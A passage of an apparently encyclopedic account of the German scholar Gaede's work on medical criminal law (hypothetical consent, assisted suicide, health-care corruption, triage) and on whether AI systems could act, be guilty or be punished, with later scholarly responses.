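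In his 89-page book of 2014, Gaede rejects this solution. He instead proposes, in the book's title, a medical criminal law with "limited" dependence on other law. In his view, a breach of the civil duty to inform should not automatically make consent void in criminal law. This excludes many minor omissions from criminal law at the outset, and the court does not have to speculate about what a patient would have said. If the consent is void, the doctor cannot argue that the patient would have consented anyway.

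A serious argument for the courts' approach is that a careless driver is not guilty of causing a death that careful driving would not have prevented, and a missing explanation may equally have made no difference. *Die hypothetische Einwilligung im Strafrecht* (Sturm, 2016) traces the dispute to different concepts of autonomy. Hypothetical consent can respect autonomy if autonomy means that treatment matches the patient's wishes, but not if it means that the patient makes the decision, because a court cannot make that decision for the patient afterwards.

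The 2003 case supports Gaede's position, since a doctor who lies about a mistake takes the decision away from the patient. The courts' solution also has a practical problem. In civil proceedings the doctor has to prove that the patient would have agreed, while in criminal proceedings the prosecution has to prove that the patient would have refused, which is nearly impossible if the patient needed the operation. Gaede's alternative has drawbacks too, because someone must decide which omissions are serious enough for criminal law, and doctors would have to follow two standards.

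### Assisted suicide

Suicide is not a crime in Germany, and neither is helping someone who freely decides on it. In December 2015 parliament made an exception with § 217 StGB, which punished *geschäftsmäßig* ("businesslike") assistance with up to three years in prison. Assistance fell under this term if the person intended to repeat it, even without payment. The ban targeted assisted suicide associations, but it could also affect a doctor willing to help more than one patient.

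Gaede discussed this second group in a 2016 article in the journal *medstra*, whose title asks whether the law puts a minority of doctors "in the pillory". On 26 February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court declared § 217 void. It held that the right to a self-determined death includes the freedom to seek help from others willing to give it, and that the ban left people hardly any real opportunity to use this freedom. Parliament may still regulate assistance, for example by requiring counselling.

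While members of parliament were preparing new bills in 2022, Gaede asked in the title of another article whether the country was returning to the old law "by detours". One of the bills would have restored a criminal ban, with exceptions for people who had seen a psychiatrist and received counselling. The Bundestag rejected it in July 2023, along with a more liberal proposal. Gaede's suspicion was reasonable, since a general ban with exceptions still makes assistance a crime in principle. However, the exceptions would have given patients a legal route to assistance that § 217 had not.

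### Corruption in health care

In March 2012 the Federal Court of Justice decided that doctors in private practice who treat publicly insured patients are neither public officials nor agents of the insurers. A drug company could therefore pay them for prescriptions without committing bribery. Parliament made such payments a crime in June 2016, with § 299a StGB applying to those who take bribes and § 299b to those who give them. Both sections cover benefits given in return for unfair preference, for instance in prescribing a product or referring a patient.

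In 2015 Gaede, Michael Lindemann and Michael Tsambikakis published "Light and shade", an article on the ministry's draft law. The government's bill still contained a second variant, which would have punished certain breaches of professional duties. Those duties differ between the regional medical associations, so the same payment might have been a crime in one state and lawful in another. Parliament removed the variant before it passed the law.

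In the 2024 chapter, Gaede describes the principles of the new offences as acceptable and capable of sensible interpretation, but he objects that the broad reading of fraud has made the offences largely unnecessary. The offences depend partly on outside rules, because a court needs some standard for what counts as unfair. Becker's thesis *Die Akzessorietät der Bestechungstatbestände im Gesundheitswesen*, published in a series Gaede co-edits, examines how such rules influence the offences.

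### Triage

In the spring of 2020, German hospitals feared that they would run out of ventilators. Most criminal lawyers agree that a doctor may choose between two patients who arrive together when only one ventilator is free, since the doctor cannot fulfil both duties. The dispute was about *ex post* triage, in which a doctor takes a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a better chance of survival. The German Ethics Council and several criminal law scholars considered this an unlawful killing.

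Gaede disagreed in a *medstra* article he wrote with Michael Kubiciel, Frank Saliger and Michael Tsambikakis. They argued that a doctor can also act lawfully when taking a ventilator from one patient to treat another. If the first patient can never be taken off the ventilator, the time of arrival decides who lives, which has little to do with need or prospects. On the other hand, if doctors may reassign ventilators, a patient on one would have to fear every new admission, and switching off the machine causes a death in a way that not connecting a patient does not.

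In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ordered parliament to protect people with disabilities from discrimination in triage. Parliament responded a year later with § 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival and barred them from withdrawing a ventilator from a patient who still needed and wanted it. Duttge criticises the ban on withdrawal because a first-come, first-served rule may particularly disadvantage people with disabilities.

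In a decision published in November 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the rule void after doctors had complained that it violated their professional freedom. The federal parliament had no power to pass it, so the matter falls to the states. The decision did not settle whether *ex post* triage is a crime. The general law on killing therefore applies to doctors again, and the disagreement of 2020 remains unresolved.

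### The journal, the institute and the handbook

Several of these articles appeared in *medstra*, the *Zeitschrift für Medizinstrafrecht*, which published its first volume in 2015. Gaede has been its managing editor since 2014, and his team in Hamburg produces it with Bielefeld University. According to Gaede and Prütting's *Aktivitätsbericht des Instituts für Medizinrecht (IMR)*, the team has also built a searchable database of more than 2,300 articles and chapters on medical criminal law published since 2015.

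The Institute for Medical Law, which Gaede directs with Prütting, combines criminal and civil law. Bucerius Law School's *Opening of the "Institute for Medical Law"* announced plans for research, teaching and continuing education. The institute's work is often practical. For example, Gaede and John Heidemann worked with Hamburg's forensic pathologists to examine how far the law allows autopsies in a pandemic, according to the Institut für Medizinrecht. Gaede also sits on the advisory board of a project on how people reach decisions about assisted suicide.

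The hospital group Asklepios has supported medical law at the school since 2017 and has agreed to cooperate until the end of 2026, according to the science news service idw. Its support is relevant when reading the institute's work because a hospital group has an interest in narrow criminal liability for doctors. However, Gaede published his book on hypothetical consent three years before the cooperation began.

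Gaede's largest contribution to legal practice in this field is the handbook *Arztstrafrecht in der Praxis* ("Doctors' criminal law in practice"), which the lawyer Klaus Ulsenheimer founded. The second edition (1998) had 389 pages. The sixth, which Gaede continued, has 1,329, of which he wrote 718. He and Prütting planned another edition for 2024, with more by Gaede on assisted dying and a new treatment of the duty to inform by Prütting and Kilian Friedrich. Gaede also took over the criminal law part of the textbook *Medizin- und Gesundheitsrecht*. Its third edition (2025), by Prütting and colleagues, gives medical criminal law considerably more weight.

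In 2023 Gaede published an article on intent to kill in health care. It deals with the trials that followed the case of Niels Högel, a nurse convicted in 2019 of murdering 85 patients. Prosecutors then charged former superiors at his hospitals with failing to stop him, and the Oldenburg Regional Court acquitted them in 2022. Such cases depend on whether a manager who has heard alarming rumours accepts that patients may die or merely hopes the rumours are false.

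Gaede announced a May 2024 lecture to Germany's teachers of medical law on the sanctions of social law and "the next career" of billing fraud. He wanted social lawyers to consider the criminal consequences when they decide that a doctor loses the right to payment. This goes further than his earlier proposals, in which he asked only the criminal courts to change their approach.

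## How Gaede came to write on artificial intelligence

After long books on fair trials and tax fraud, Gaede published a short one on robots, *Künstliche Intelligenz – Rechte und Strafen für Roboter?* ("Artificial intelligence – rights and punishments for robots?"; Gaede, 2019). Nomos published it as volume 18 of the series *Robotik und Recht* ("Robotics and law"). According to its subtitle, the book is a plea for regulating AI "beyond its mere application".

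Gaede's publication list does not show why he turned to AI. Apart from the book, it contains no title on the subject up to July 2022, though it leaves out his journalistic pieces. Two of his older topics are related, but neither proves what led him to write the book. He has written commentaries on computer fraud (§ 263a StGB), an offence that parliament created in 1986 because a machine cannot form the mistaken belief that ordinary fraud requires. He also published an article in 2009 on the trend towards a "normative" understanding of intent, in which courts ascribe intent to a defendant more than they look for a state of mind. Supporters of punishing robots argue similarly that if courts already judge people's intent and guilt from the outside, they could in principle judge a machine the same way.

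### The electronic person

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people for damage done by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial option was to eventually give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons". The robots themselves would then have to make good any damage they caused.

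The law already treats companies as persons in this sense, since a company can own property, owe money and appear in court. An electronic person, or e-person, would have its own fund or insurance. Someone injured by a robot could claim on that fund or insurance without proving which programmer, manufacturer or user had made a mistake.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts objected to the idea in an open letter to the Commission, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do. Wendehorst (2020), a professor of civil law in Vienna, also rejects the e-person. In her view, any gaps in liability have more to do with connected devices, which make it hard to find the cause of damage, and with software updates, which are hard to classify legally. The Commission never proposed the new status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have neither legal personality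 nor human conscience.

German-speaking criminal lawyers had meanwhile taken up the subject. Gless, in *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person* (2017), discussed an unpublished draft of rules by Kurt Seelmann, starting from the principle that criminal law addresses human beings. Gless and Seelmann had already edited *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (2016), a volume in the series in which Gaede's book later appeared. It contains essays by Gerhard Seher on whether intelligent agents can be "persons" in criminal law and by Jonathan Erhardt and Martino Mona on the robot as a legal person. It also has a historical part on the liability of slave owners, which is relevant because a Roman slave could make contracts and do damage while the law treated him as property. Nomos had advertised an earlier volume in the series, *Robotik im Kontext von Recht und Moral* (Hilgendorf, 2014), with the question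 of whether existing legal and moral concepts fit the interaction between humans and machines.

Gaede joined a debate that had been going on for several years, at a time when the e-person was in the news. This is only a guess, but that may be enough to explain why he wrote the book.

### Whether a robot can act and be guilty

A conviction in Germany requires an action and guilt. Guilt means that the offender is personally to blame for what happened. Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, surveys how scholars have applied these two requirements to AI. They agree that AI systems cannot be guilty "at present", but some think this could change.

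Most accounts of action require some connection to a will. Eric Hilgendorf suggested in 2012 that a robot's program could take the place of the will, since people also follow rules and nobody knows whether the human brain does anything more. Ibold objects that all technology follows rules, so on Hilgendorf's view a light switch would act when the lamp goes on, and a car would act when it runs someone over. For Gless and Thomas Weigend, writing in 2014, the test was whether an agent can set its own goals. They thought an intelligent agent could choose the means to a goal but not the goal itself. Claus Roxin and Luís Greco rule out machines altogether, because they define an action as the expression of a personality.

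Guilt is the harder requirement. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice based it on free will, reasoning that offenders deserve blame because they could have chosen to obey the law. Since nobody can prove free will, many scholars now follow Roxin and ask whether the offender could respond to the legal rule at the time. If so, the law treats the offender as free by a kind of social convention.

A convention could in principle include machines. Jan Joerden expected in 2013 that robots would sooner or later give people the impression of having free will, and he thought this impression was what counted. But he also thought a robot would have to explain whether it considered its conduct permitted or forbidden, and why, which he did not expect robots to manage for the foreseeable future. Language models now routinely produce such explanations, so this part of his objection has lost its force. His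 other claim remains, that knowing the law means understanding its values, which he did not believe anyone could encode in ones and zeros.

Others start from the purpose of punishment. According to Günther Jakobs, society ascribes guilt when it needs to do so to uphold a rule that someone has broken. In *Roboter in der Verantwortung?*, Simmler and Markwalder (2017) applied this theory to robots. When a printer fails, people stop relying on it and call the manufacturer, but when a person steals, they still expect others to respect property and insist that the thief was wrong. As Ibold recounts their argument, people may one day react to robots as they do to thieves, whatever the robots can really do, because robots will seem human enough for their misconduct to call a rule into question.

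This theory avoids the problem of free will, but it makes guilt depend on appearances. A manufacturer could make a robot a better candidate for punishment by giving it a sad face and a pleasant voice. Ibold points out that existing humanoid robots and chatbots such as ChatGPT might already qualify. Bijan Fateh-Moghadam uses the same theory but also requires real ability. A self-driving car may be programmed to avoid pedestrians, but in his view it does not understand the ban on killing, so it cannot disappoint anyone who expects it to obey that ban.

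### Ibold's answer to Gaede

Ibold's book is her Habilitation thesis from Munich, which Frank Saliger supervised. Gaede, Saliger's former assistant, co-edits the series in which it appeared, *Neue Schriften zum Strafrecht*. The book deals with manufacturers' criminal liability for negligent killing and negligent injury caused by AI products. Gaede works on the same two offences in health care, and in his 2022 list he announced a 188-page contribution on them.

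Ibold discusses the liability of AI itself because it could reduce human liability. German law generally lets people rely on others to do their part properly, and someone else's later independent decision can break the link between an act and its result. If the law recognised a robot as a responsible agent, its manufacturer could use both arguments.

Ibold thinks that would defeat the purpose. An e-person in civil law would at least help victims get money, and the manufacturer could be required to pay into its fund. Criminal law does not allow anyone to be punished for another's guilt, so punishing the robot would not make it easier to convict the manufacturer. She also sees no reason to let manufacturers off, because they can still correct their systems. Even a system that keeps learning in use can be taken offline and retrained.

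Ibold also argues that only human beings can be responsible in criminal law. She bases this on the constitution. Article 1 of the Basic Law protects human dignity, and the Federal Constitutional Court derives from it the principle that there is no punishment without guilt. Parliament cannot amend Article 1 in a way that affects its principles, so Ibold concludes that no AI system can be a responsible agent while the Basic Law is in force. She also finds it plausible that machines lack experiences and understanding, but she does not rely on this because philosophers disagree and nobody can prove it.

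This raises the question of who counts as human, on which Ibold cites page 40 of Gaede's book. She rejects Annika Wigger's 2020 argument that humans create both other humans and AI systems, and notes that Gaede argues similarly. The argument weakens a common objection to treating machines as persons, that they exist only because someone else wanted them for some purpose. Parents also have reasons for having children, and this is not usually thought to diminish the children's rights.

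Ibold replies that a human being is someone born of a mother, and she adds Greco's remark that killing a person is different from formatting a hard disk. Her reply is strong as an account of the Basic Law, because Article 1 was certainly written with people in mind. It is less convincing as an answer to the comparison, because birth identifies who is human but does not explain why only humans can deserve blame.

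The comparison removes one reason for refusing to treat a machine as a person, but it does not commit Gaede to punishing robots, because a machine would still have to meet whatever other conditions apply. Ibold's constitutional argument leaves open the question of rights, the other half of Gaede's title. She distinguishes between those who have duties under the law and those whom it protects, and her argument concerns only the first group. A legal system could therefore protect an AI system without being able to punish it, much as German law protects animals from cruelty but no longer puts them on trial.

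### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Most German-language monographs still reject criminal liability for AI itself, both under current law and as a reform. Spilgies (2026), in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, lists six from 2021 to 2025, including Ibold's. In another of the six, Anna Lohmann leaves some room for a change in social attitudes but expects that a robot's offence would usually turn out to be a technical fault, for which the developer is responsible. Monika Simmler, who wrote another, had been more open to criminal liability for AI in her 2017 article with Markwalder.

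Two doctoral theses published in 2025 go in the other direction. Lasse Ferdinand Quarck, whose thesis at Kiel received the highest grade, wants to make "strong" AI, meaning AI with abilities equal to a human's, punishable as an e-person. He starts from cases in which a self-learning system does harm although its manufacturer, programmer and user have all taken proper care. None of them is then negligent, because the law permits the remaining risk. Quarck thinks that people would lose confidence in the law if nobody answered for the harm.

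Spilgies, who reviewed the thesis, considers this circular. A robot can only damage confidence in a rule if people already see it as someone capable of breaking rules, which is what Quarck has to prove. He says the same reasoning could justify punishing children. He also complains that Quarck ignores those who doubt that there is a gap in responsibility, including Wolfgang Wohlers, for whom Gaede worked in Zurich.

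Quarck does not want to leave personhood to convention alone, because people might then be taken in by a program that merely seems intelligent. He requires an AI to be aware of consequences and able to weigh them. A committee from several disciplines would eventually have to decide when AI has crossed the threshold, which he places some decades away. AI has advanced so quickly that a decision then may come too late.

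Quarck's treatment of free will is the weakest part of his argument. He says that an AI system whose behaviour is demonstrably determined cannot be guilty, but he assumes that autonomous robots are not determined. Spilgies finds it surprising that people should be able to build free will into a machine when they cannot even prove that they have it themselves. Oddly, the rule would also mean that a system could lose its guilt as soon as engineers understood it well enough to show that it was determined.

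Lisa Möllenbeck's *Maschinenstrafrecht* ("Machine criminal law") is more cautious. She accepts that machines are still too different from humans to commit crimes. But she sees the same difficulty with negligence as Quarck, since a self-learning system has so many options that hardly anyone can foresee the action that leads to harm. Liability without fault would not solve this, because criminal law requires guilt. She therefore proposes that the state order the manufacturer or programmer to reprogram the system, or reprogram it itself. This would be a disciplinary measure, not a punishment.

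Schiemann (2026), in *Lisa Möllenbeck*, credits the thesis with looking for a solution rather than simply rejecting the idea. But she doubts that people feel a need to punish AI, and she says the thesis lacks a technical explanation of how a sanction would influence a machine. She is also unconvinced by the disciplinary label, because disciplinary law protects institutions such as the civil service against misconduct by their own members, and a robot belongs to no such institution. She would prefer a form of liability law with a right of control.

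Quarck also mentions reprogramming as a reason why punishing AI could work. But a manufacturer would reprogram any faulty system, and Hilgendorf had argued in 2012 that there was no practical need to ascribe free will to robots as long as they could be reprogrammed. Market surveillance authorities can already order companies to correct or recall dangerous products. It is hard to see why a sanction against AI should belong to criminal law unless it adds something to such an order.
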